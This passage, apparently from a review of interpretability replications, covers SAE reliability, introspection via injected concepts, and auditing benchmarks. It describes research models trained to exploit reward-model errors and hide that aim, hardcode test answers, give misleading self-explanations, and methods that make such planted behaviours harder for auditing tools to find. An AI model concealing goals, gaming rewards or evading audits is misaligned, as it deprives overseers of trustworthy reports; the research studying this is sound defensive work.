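- **Descriptions that don't distinguish features.** Five features in layer 18 had different coffee-related descriptions. The researchers chose ten words to suit each one, and for only two of the five lists did the matching feature have the highest activation.
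- **Unexpected dependence on context.** A feature for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", stayed inactive on the word "coffee" alone but activated on "cup of poison".
- **Activation almost everywhere.** A feature described as concerning climate change was active on more than 96 percent of all tokens.
- **Unpredictable steering.** Strengthening a tennis feature by 1 changed Llama's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2. One coffee feature produced coffee at a strength of 5 and tea at 6, and by 8 Llama's grammar was starting to fail.

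Ronge and colleagues conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations but is often not reliable enough for safety work. Their evidence supports a warning better than an estimate of how often the method fails, because they picked their examples instead of sampling at random. They say they lacked the resources for a representative study. They argue that even a few easily found faults are a cause for concern in a safety method. That is reasonable if a developer relies on every feature to match its description, but such faults are less damaging if the developer has checked the specific features it cites.

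The faults may have arisen because the SAE combined different concepts in one feature, o4-mini described a good feature badly, or the steering went wrong. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, roughly a thousand times as many as each Llama Scope SAE, and its features came from a different model. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume similar models develop similar features. Their results therefore cast doubt on the method's general reliability, but do not establish whether Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature is what Anthropic took it to be.

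### Counting characters and representing emotions

Two smaller projects concern particular findings. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a language model can keep track of how many characters it has written since the last line break, which helps it decide when to start a new line. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the same ability in five families of open models. The researchers split 1,000 long documents into 150-character lines and measured how often each model predicted a line break in the right place.

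The GPT-2 models succeeded at this 12 to 20 percent of the time, while the Gemma 2 models succeeded 71 to 78 percent of the time. Size did not explain the difference, since GPT-2 XL scored 19.7 percent and the smaller Pythia-410m scored 63.8 percent. T-Tech suspects that the training data mattered more, particularly how much formatted text it contained.

T-Tech then fitted linear probes to predict the character count from each layer's activations. It scored each probe by *R*², the share of the variation in the count that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect.

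| Model | Best layer | *R*² at that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 |

Most of these models clearly encode the count, so the general finding reappeared. However, Anthropic had found the signal strongest in the earliest layers, and none of the open models had its strongest signal in the first two layers.

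The probe scores are also a poor guide to behaviour. Pythia-160m scores slightly higher than Pythia-410m but predicted line breaks correctly only 36 percent of the time, a little over half as often as the larger model. T-Tech says the probe evidence is correlational. T-Tech also examined SAE features that track position and found, as Ronge and colleagues had, that the automatic descriptions often sounded plausible but missed what the feature did.

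The second project starts from Anthropic's finding that some directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations correspond to emotions. These directions predict which activities Claude says it prefers, and steering with them changes those preferences. Anthropic did not release its code, so Hong rebuilt the experiment for Llama 3.1 8B with the help of an AI coding agent (*Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, 2026). Like Anthropic, Hong used 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions. The direction for an emotion is the average activation on its stories minus the average over all the stories, corrected for unrelated variation.

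The vectors' ability to detect emotions reappeared in Llama. Hong wrote 12 short scenarios that each implied an emotion without naming it, and the vector for the implied emotion matched best in 9 of them. The link between the vectors and preferences was also close to the original. The correlation between the "hostile" vector and how much the model liked an activity was −0.74 in Claude and −0.71 in Llama.

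Steering gave the opposite result. In Claude, adding the vector for an emotion associated with liked activities made activities more attractive, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions. In Llama, the correlation was −0.96, and only 3 of the 35 emotions moved preferences in the expected direction. Hong's explanation is that positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls. An earlier trial with fewer kinds of activity gives this some support, because the effect there had the expected sign.

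There are several reasons to treat the steering result with caution:

- The effects were tiny. Adding "blissful" to Claude raised its preference scores by 212 points on average, whereas adding "content" to Llama lowered them by 4.6. Hong attributes this to Llama's weaker preferences, but Llama's scores span a range only 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, and the effect is about 46 times smaller.
- Anthropic's paper left out six details that Hong needed, including exactly which layers to steer, so the two experiments may have differed in ways that matter.
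- Hong reports some cosine similarities as high as 2, although that measure cannot exceed 1. At least one quantity in the report is mislabelled or wrong.
- Hong first tried several open models and chose Llama 3.1 8B because the results reappeared best there. The successes therefore probably overstate how well the findings carry over to open models in general.

Hong reports in the abstract that 9 of 11 checks passed, but the summary table lists 10 passes. One of the passes is the steering correlation, which counted because the threshold applied to its absolute value.

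None of the four replications is a peer-reviewed publication. Nanda wrote an invited commentary, Ronge and colleagues posted a preprint, and T-Tech published a project page. Hong's report is a personal project on the author's website.

### What developers release

How easily outsiders can run such tests depends a good deal on what the developer publishes. Hong had to guess at missing details, while Nanda had a full description of the method, with tests for checking a new lens. He reports that a coding agent given the paper reproduced the J-lens fairly well. His team also tried it on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, where four prompts took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Within days of the paper's release, *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced ready-made lenses for 36 open models on Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability tools. The largest of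 these models was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

NLAs are much more expensive to make, so Anthropic's releases matter more for them. The company released finished NLAs for versions of Qwen 2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3 to accompany Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues' *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Anyone can try them through Neuronpedia without training their own.

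None of these is the tool that Anthropic used on Claude. An NLA consists of retrained copies of the model it is built for, whether that is Gemma or Claude. Developers also choose a layer, a collection of text and an amount of training for each NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for three Claude models, chose the settings for each according to what was practical, and warn against treating the three as a controlled comparison. A reviewer who tests the Gemma NLA is testing the training method and one NLA made with it. Even if that NLA is accurate, the one for Claude could have had too little training or a badly chosen layer.

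A reviewer might hope to bridge this gap by comparing how accurately each NLA rebuilds activations. Anthropic's own figures suggest that this would not be enough. The usual measure is

1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (variance of the activations)

The rebuild score equals 1 for a perfect rebuild and 0 for an NLA that always guesses the average activation. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether its descriptions contained the right information. Differences between the models make this result hard to interpret, but it shows that a lower rebuild score need not mean worse descriptions.

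The same problem affects other tools to different degrees. The model's weights and a few prompts almost entirely determine a J-lens, so two people who compute one for the same model should get similar results. SAEs depend more on the researcher's choices. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE with 1 million features had one feature for San Francisco, while SAEs with 4 million and 34 million features had two and eleven, respectively. So even on a single model, a researcher's findings depend partly on which instance of the tool they use.

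Model size is another difference. Andy Xu, an independent contributor, trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lin and Chanin found the NLA surprisingly usable for simple concepts, but could not get it to reveal planning in poetry, whereas Anthropic's NLA had shown Claude Opus 4.6 preparing to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The small model may not plan its rhymes, or its NLA may be too weak to describe the plan.

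### Method, finding or neither

The table below separates methods that worked on an open model from findings that reappeared in one. Some results appear under both headings because researchers often need the method to look for the finding.

| Outcome | Results |
|---|---|
| Method reproduced | J-lens readings on Qwen; SAE features and basic steering on Llama; emotion vectors that detect implied emotions in Llama |
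| Finding reproduced, at least in part | Qwen can hold a concept in mind when told to; most of the open models tested track the distance from the last line break; emotion vectors in Llama predict its preferences |
| Neither | J-lens results on poetry and arithmetic in Qwen; the direction of emotion steering in Llama; planning in poetry with the 1.5-billion-parameter NLA |

The unreliable SAE features don't fit neatly into any row. The method worked on Llama in the way Anthropic had demonstrated, but not consistently enough for a safety argument.

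The findings in the middle row make it more plausible that language models in general have these properties. But they mostly concern harmless abilities, which any capable model might learn from ordinary text. None of the four replications tested whether an open model recognises a safety test without revealing it in its output, or whether it conceals an intention to deceive. Developers would cite findings of this sort in a safety argument.

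## What does a failed replication on an open model mean?

Each replication described so far reproduced at least part of the original result. In 2026, an independent researcher repeated a different Anthropic experiment on a very large open model and had no successes in 400 trials. The original result might be false, Claude might differ from other models, or something might have gone wrong in the rerun. Other researchers have run similar tests on open models, including the same one, and their results help narrow down the possible explanations.

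### How Lindsey tested Claude

The original experiment, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran, asks whether Claude notices when a researcher changes its activations. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced the results in October 2025, and Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the details. A model can talk plausibly about its inner states without any access to them. Lindsey therefore put a known concept into the activations, so that he could compare Claude's report with the truth:

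1. Choose a word, such as "dust". Record the model's activations just before it replies to "Tell me about dust", and subtract the average for other words. The result is a vector for the concept. Lindsey did this for 50 random words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
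4. On injection trials, add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply.

Claude Sonnet 4 graded the replies. A trial counted as a success only if the reply met four criteria:

- It said that there was an injected thought.
- It named the right concept.
- It reported the injection before it mentioned the concept.
- It was coherent.

The rule about order exists because steering makes a model talk about the concept whether or not it detects the injection. In one trial, Claude denied noticing anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of an unrelated sentence, and then said it had detected an injection. It could have inferred the injection from reading its own text.

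Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Most other Claude models did worse. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Base models, which have had no post-training, often claimed injections that had not happened, and none did better than chance. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

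### The rerun on Llama

*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes the failed attempt. Its author chose the largest open Llama model as the closest available match for Opus, whose size Anthropic does not disclose. The author injected two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths into layer 84 of 126, which is about as deep as the best layer in Claude. None of the 400 trials met all four criteria, and none of the 80 trials without an injection produced a false positive. The author also found nothing in extra runs at layers 70, 90 and 100, and at more closely spaced strengths.

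Llama wrote normal text at low injection strengths but never mentioned the concept, and at high strengths it mentioned the concept but wrote nonsense, such as the word "caps" dozens of times in a row. At some intermediate strengths, Claude can report the injection and still write coherently, but the author found no strength at which Llama did both.

The author lists several reasons the result might be wrong. To save money, the author ran Llama with weights rounded to 8 bits, which could have distorted the activations. The injection code was probably different from Anthropic's, and the budget limited the test to two concepts. The author's "weakly held" conclusion is that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training, at the scale of its largest models.

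The 400 trials test only two concepts, so they are weaker evidence than 400 trials of different concepts would be. Suppose that a fifth of all concepts always worked and the rest never did. The overall success rate would be 20 percent, but two concepts chosen at random would both fail 64 percent of the time, however often each was tested. The author chose concepts that had worked on Claude, but different ones may work on Llama. Neither concept is among the 50 words behind the 20 percent figure, and Lindsey had picked the "all caps" example by hand.

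### What other researchers found in open models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts, and also tested Qwen3 235B. Llama reported an injection in up to 31.7 percent of its coherent replies and named the right concept in up to 12.9 percent, with no false positives in 50 control trials. Both peaks came from injections at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through the model. The effect almost disappeared in later layers, with detection falling to 4.3 percent at layer 70 and correct naming to 0.7 percent at layer 80.

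The rerun covered only layers 70 to 100. At a rate of 0.7 percent, 400 trials would yield about three successes, and Lindsey's stricter criteria could easily rule those out, so the two results hardly conflict. Using the relative depth that worked best in Claude was a sensible guess, but that depth was probably wrong for Llama.

Llama would also score lower at layer 30 under Lindsey's criteria. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of their percentages and did not require the model to report the injection before naming the concept. They also told their grader, Claude 3 Haiku, to be very lenient and, for example, accept "cold" for "snow".

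They also doubt that the models can identify the injected concept. Wrong guesses were unrelated to it, and "apple" accounted for 74.8 percent of Qwen's and 21.3 percent of Llama's. When they stopped steering Qwen before its reply began, it still reported injections about as often, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that the models detect something unusual, and that continued steering then helps produce the concept's name.

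In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector even earlier. They injected it only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed an opening exchange, then asked the model about the injection. They measured the probability of the answer "yes" instead of collecting written replies. By default, an injection raised this probability only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, an injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent.

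The logit lens showed a strong "yes" signal around layers 58 to 62 of 64, but the signal faded in the last few layers. A researcher who looked only at written replies to the default prompt would have missed it. The best prompt also differed between models. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

In the third set of experiments, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. They measured how often Gemma reported an injection, and how often it both reported the injection and correctly named the concept, in either order. At a low injection strength, these rates were 10.8 and 4.6 percent. When they removed a direction in Gemma's activations that is responsible for refusing requests, the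 rates rose to 63.8 and 24.1 percent, while false positives rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Gemma can apparently detect many more injections than it normally reports.

| Test | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Replies that met all four criteria | About 20% at the best setting |
| *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* | Llama 3.1 405B | Replies that met all four criteria | 0 of 400 |
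| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | Detection and correct naming, among coherent replies | Up to 31.7% and 12.9% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Probability of "yes" after an injection | 0.3% by default, 39.9% with the document |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Detection, and detection with correct naming | 10.8% and 4.6% at low strength |

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the models. A drop in a combined score also doesn't show which part failed, so *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), which tested six open models that process both images and text, reports the parts separately.

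### Five explanations for the null result

The layer, the injection strength, the 8-bit weights or the code could each have kept the replication from detecting an ability that Llama has. Injection strengths are especially hard to copy from one model to another. In Gemma 3 27B, *Did I See It or Think It?* found that concept vectors were about twenty times longer at layer 41 than at layer 21, so the same multiplier produces very different changes at the two layers.

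The easiest test is to repeat the rerun at layer 30, once with 8-bit weights and once at full precision. The author could also run the code on a model that is known to report injections. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) ran this kind of test on a model trained to report steering, and its method distinguished injected trials from clean ones almost perfectly. If the rerun's code passed such a test and still found nothing in Llama at any layer, implementation would no longer be a likely explanation for the failed replication.

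The replication may have failed because of the concepts it tested, "love" and "all caps." Detection varies widely between concepts. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected "Trees" in 97 percent of trials and "Monuments" in none. To test this explanation, the author could use all 50 of Lindsey's words and keep everything else the same. If some of them worked, the choice of concepts would explain the failure. Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that few would work in Llama's later layers.

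**Size.** Opus might be much larger than the 405-billion-parameter Llama, but the evidence that the ability appears only above a certain size is weak. Qwen3 235B is smaller than that Llama and reported injections more often, in up to 53.9 percent of coherent replies. Lindsey found no strong link between general capability and score among Claude models other than Opus 4 and 4.1. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned, with special training, to name injected concepts that were not in that training.

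A proper test would compare models of several sizes from one family, all with the same post-training, and search for the best layer in each. If success rose steadily with size, a larger Llama might well pass, but outsiders still couldn't say where Claude belongs on that curve.

Researchers can isolate the effect of post-training by starting from the same base model and changing only the later training. Macar and colleagues came close to this with OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, it claimed injections 11.5 percentage points more often in trials without one than in trials with one. After direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, it could tell the two kinds of trial apart, with a detection rate 9.8 percentage points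 above its false positive rate.

They then ran their own versions of the second stage. Training on correctly ordered pairs produced a gap of 14.4 points, but shuffling which answer counted as better reduced the gap to 0.6. Post-training therefore matters. But preference data from any one subject area was enough to produce some ability, so the ability doesn't seem to require a recipe that only Anthropic has. A researcher could test whether post-training explains Llama's failure by giving Llama further preference training, or removing its refusal direction, and checking whether any replies then meet all four criteria.

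**The original result may be wrong.** The 20 percent figure could be too high because Lindsey reported the best result from many layers and strengths. A reworded version of the question gave 18 percent in 50 trials, which is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic could settle this by repeating the experiment with new words, a layer chosen in advance and human graders.

Alternatively, the number could be right but misinterpreted. *Introspection or entropy?* argues this from tests on 14 open models. On this account, an injection makes a model less sure of any confident answer, so a firm "no" to the question about injected thoughts moves towards "yes". The vector is still active as the model continues, which makes it likely to write the concept's name. Neither effect requires the model to recognise anything about its own state.

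The author's main evidence is a mismatch test. The author asks the model whether it detects a thought about oceans, while injecting either "oceans" or an unrelated concept such as "masquerades". If the model could detect the content of the injection, it should favour "yes" more strongly when the two match. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference. In the comments, a researcher from Pearson-Vogel's team objected that the author had left the injection on while the model answered. In their own experiment, the team switched it off first, and on some prompts Qwen still picked the injected concept from a list far more often than chance.

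Another limitation of the mismatch test is that a model which detects an anomaly but not its content, as Lederman and Mahowald describe, would fail it too. A sharper test would compare the question about injected thoughts with unrelated questions to which the model answers "no" just as confidently before the injection. If the injection shifted only the answer about injected thoughts, general uncertainty could not explain the shift.

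*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models, the shift towards "yes" on the question about injected thoughts was largely a general bias towards "yes". It adds that this might not be true of a model as large as Claude Opus 4. Lindsey asked Claude unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers. But he only counted answers, so he could have missed a bias that made Claude less confident in "no" without changing its answer to "yes".

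### What the null result counts against

The rerun's author says the result falsifies the idea that large post-trained models can generally introspect. It does count against a strong version of that idea, in which any large assistant passes Lindsey's test with the setting that worked on Claude. But Lederman and Mahowald's results for the same model make it hard to say that Llama can't introspect at all. A developer who wanted to rely on introspective self-reports would have to test each model separately and search for its best settings.

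The failed rerun is very weak evidence about the Claude result, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. Given what Lederman and Mahowald found in Llama's later layers, it would probably have failed whether or not Lindsey was right. Lederman and Mahowald's partial success also doesn't confirm the 20 percent figure.

In the comments below the post, the rerun's author called the mismatch test on Claude the decisive experiment and noted that only someone at Anthropic could run it. If Claude passed with the steering switched off before its answer, that would be strong evidence that it has some access to the injected content. If it failed, it might still be detecting that something was unusual, and Anthropic would need the comparison with equally confident answers to check.

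## How can a reviewer tell whether a tool's reading is correct?

A reviewer can judge whether a tool's reading is correct only if the right answer is available from another source. Lindsey knew the right answer when he tested Claude because he chose which concepts to inject. In ordinary use, the reviewer has no such answer, and an NLA's plausible guess from the prompt's topic reads the same as a correct description.

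A reviewer can train a known behaviour into an open-weight model, then check whether the tool's reading matches it. Researchers call the trained model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology labs.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the tool helped, because the investigator usually sees the model's replies too and may have found the behaviour there. A fair test therefore needs a black-box baseline, meaning a second investigator with the same information and budget but no tool. The difference between their scores is the tool's contribution, which researchers call uplift.

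### Planting an answer

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of this kind, on a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. During training, a chatbot learns to give answers that score well with a reward model, a second AI that imitates human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also exploited errors outside the 47, which suggests it had learned a general aim of scoring well with reward models. Further training taught it never to admit this aim.

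Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three found the hidden objective. The key step for those three was finding the few training documents about the errors. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed. The best team needed only 90 minutes of one researcher's time. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the SAE features that became active, and found one for reward-model errors.

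This SAE result was less impressive than it looked, because a baseline Anthropic ran found the same training documents from the same sentence without using the model's activations. The baseline was a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The SAE did better on a different query. A semantic search for Claude's chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes, whereas the features active while Claude wrote the recipe included some for reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that they were a cause of Claude adding chocolate.

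Anthropic said this work did not settle whether interpretability helps audits in practice. It involved one model and four teams, and the teams could not repeat the audit once they knew the answer. Outsiders couldn't repeat it either, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is closed.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, dealt with these limits by planting 14 behaviours in an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and replacing the human teams with an AI agent that can play any number of times. The behaviours include constant flattery, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and passing off hardcoded answers to test cases as working code. Each one comes in four versions, which makes 56 models, because the researchers combined two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of hiding it:

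- **Planting.** In transcript distillation, the model learns from conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learns from invented documents that describe the behaviour, such as reports of fictional safety tests.
- **Hiding.** In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates evasive answers to questions that had earlier drawn a confession. In a stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), the training also penalises the original confessions.

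The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if another model judges any of them to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 35.5% |
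| Text completion, with help | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with help | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with help | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's answer. "With help" means another model generated many varied prompts for the tool. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, none of the three beat the baseline.

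White-box tools helped or hurt depending on how the researchers had trained the model. On document-trained models with the weaker hiding method, adding a white-box tool raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. On transcript-trained models with the same hiding method, it made almost no difference. When KTO was the hiding method, the investigator did 3 to 4 percentage points worse with these tools than without them. A researcher who tested only one of the four versions could have become confident in a wrong opinion of white-box tools.

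A low score in this game doesn't necessarily mean that the tool gave false readings. On a model that hardcodes answers to test cases, the SAE showed relevant features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering instead made models admit to faults they didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. Sheshadri and colleagues call the difference between what a tool reveals and what an agent achieves with it the tool-to-agent gap. To check whether readings are correct, a reviewer should therefore compare them directly with the planted answer, as well as measuring whether they help an investigator.

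White-box tools had clear successes. With a document-trained model that had a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone, 8 using an SAE and 14 using an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 using assisted prefilling, which requires no access to activations.

### Why planted behaviours can be too easy to find

A model organism typically learns its behaviour from thousands of examples on one subject. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this kind of training leaves a trace in the model's activations even when the model processes unrelated text.

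They ran the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens, they took the average difference between the two models' activations at a middle layer:

*δ* = average of (*h*(fine-tuned) − *h*(original))

They then converted *δ* into words and used it as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". When they steered a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote something about "cozy cat coffee".

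The test used 33 model organisms, built on seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An agent that had the readings and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91 percent of the organisms. With no questions, it did so for 82 percent. The best agent without the readings could ask 50 questions and identified the subject for 39 percent.

By the standard of the black-box baseline this is an excellent result, but what the readings reveal may be a side effect of narrow training. To find out why the mark appears, Minder and colleagues removed it while the model ran:

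*h*′ = *P* *h*(original) + (*I* − *P*) *h*(fine-tuned), where *P* = *δδ*ᵀ / ‖*δ*‖²

The matrix *P* picks out the part of an activation that lies along *δ*, and *I* is the identity matrix. The formula replaces the fine-tuned model's value along *δ* with the original model's and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own fine-tuning documents. Two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much in training that replacing its activations along almost any direction made its predictions worse.

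Overfitting would produce this result. Every fine-tuning document is about the same subject, so the model can reduce its training errors by representing that subject all the time, regardless of the text. Broad training of the kind that produces a chat assistant left little or no detectable trace. A tool that can identify the training subject of a model fine-tuned on 40,000 documents about cakes may therefore find nothing in a model whose unwanted behaviour came from varied training.

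Mixing ordinary text into the training, at one sample for every ten fine-tuning documents, weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade rose above the mark for naming the general topic. But the models also learned the false facts less thoroughly, Llama 3.2 1B most of all, so part of the drop in grades could have come from the behaviour being weaker rather than better hidden.

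Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the two by holding the strength of the behaviour roughly constant. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small open models (OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B): belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each behaviour, adjusting the amount of training and the learning rate until nearly all versions showed the behaviour at rates within 6 percentage points of a reference version. This produced 61 models, including some repeat runs.

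Six of the methods fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The remaining method, integrated training, is closer to how a deployed model might acquire a quirk. The researchers altered some of the preference data from a stage of OLMo's original post-training to favour the quirk, then reran that stage, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else.

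The researchers then applied activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens. They left SAEs out of the main results because SAEs gave so little usable signal. For most combinations of tool and behaviour, some versions were much easier to read than others, although all behaved alike. No ranking of the training methods held across behaviours, tools and base models, though integrated training often produced some of the hardest models to read.

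Another set of 96 models was harder still. The researchers made these by distillation, which here meant training a fresh model of the other family on the answers of another model, called the teacher. The teacher was either an existing organism or a model that had only been instructed to show the behaviour.

| How the model acquired the behaviour | Success rate of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average of all methods | 41.1% |
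| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation from a teacher trained on preference pairs | 5.6% |

The average across all distilled models with trained teachers was 16.3 percent. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data are often written in an unnatural style, which leaves its own signature. A distilled model doesn't pick up that signature because it learns only from its teacher's ordinary answers.

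Mixing in unrelated data was an unreliable remedy. In eight comparisons on OLMo, it lowered the accuracy of activation oracles twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, which weaker learning in their mixed models could partly explain. The two groups also planted different behaviours and scored their tools differently.

Chance in training is a less likely explanation for the spread. When Szablewski and colleagues repeated the training with the data in a different order, the scores changed little. They had the resources to do this only for the cake models, which were hard to read anyway.

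Suppose a reviewer plants one behaviour in Gemma by one method, and an activation oracle finds it. This shows that the oracle can read that behaviour when it is planted that way. The oracle might well have failed on a model that behaved identically but had the behaviour planted by another method. If the reviewer's method leaves a trace so strong that even a poor tool would find it, the pass has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

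AuditBench is less exposed to this problem because it uses four versions of each behaviour. But it didn't match the versions for behavioural strength, so some of the differences between them may reflect how often each one shows the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that researchers test every tool on models made in several ways, include distilled ones, and always match and report behavioural strength. Their models are tiny by current standards and the behaviours they studied are harmless, so nobody knows how large the spread would be for a behaviour such as deception in a model a hundred times the size.

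Their best results also generally required comparing against the original model. A developer may have no suitable earlier version of a deployed model, and an outside reviewer of a closed model has neither version.

### What a tool adds to the transcript

If a model truthfully explains its behavior when asked, an investigator with a white-box tool can look successful merely because anyone could get the answer simply by asking. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando*, and they built a test around it.

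Pando consists of 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B. Researchers trained each one to make a yes-or-no decision from ten named fields of information by following a rule. In one illustration, the decision is yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. A third of the models also learned to explain their decisions truthfully, another third learned no explanations, and the rest learned to confidently cite fields that their rule doesn't use.

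As the investigator, GPT-5.1 receives ten of a model's decisions, usually with one tool's output for the same ten inputs, and infers a rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 further inputs. The score is the percentage of those 90 inputs on which the rule predicts the model's decision.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
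| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the model's explanation of itself was truthful, it was more useful than any tool. When the explanation was misleading or missing, only the two gradient-based methods clearly beat the baseline, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. A gradient here measures how much a small change in the representation of each field would shift the model's answer between yes and no. Relevance patching refines the same idea. Circuit tracing, which is meant to map how internal features influence one another, did no better than the baseline, and neither did SAEs or the logit lens.

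Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let *D* be the examples, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. For an ideal investigator,

0 ≤ accuracy with *W* − accuracy without *W* ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

The term *I* measures how much the tool's output adds to what the examples, the explanation and the new input already reveal about the decision. If the tool only restates what is in the transcript, *I* is zero, so even a correct reading gives a perfect investigator no additional evidence.

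Zhong and colleagues examined what predicted each tool's scores for individual fields in 80 of the models, which decide whether to buy a car. With relevance patching, the best predictor was whether the model's rule used the field, which accounted for about 56 percent of the variation in scores. With the logit lens, the field's use in the rule accounted for about 2 percent, while the identity of the field accounted for 47 percent. The logit lens gave some fields higher scores than others whether or not they affected the decision. A reviewer who took a high logit lens score for "colour" as a sign that the model was deciding by colour would often have been wrong, even if the model was representing colour.

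Relevance patching was also good at identifying the right fields. For models without explanations, it scored 78.4 out of 100, compared with 61.6 for the baseline, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. Much of this advantage did not show up in the accuracy figures because the investigator also had to guess the rule's exact thresholds.

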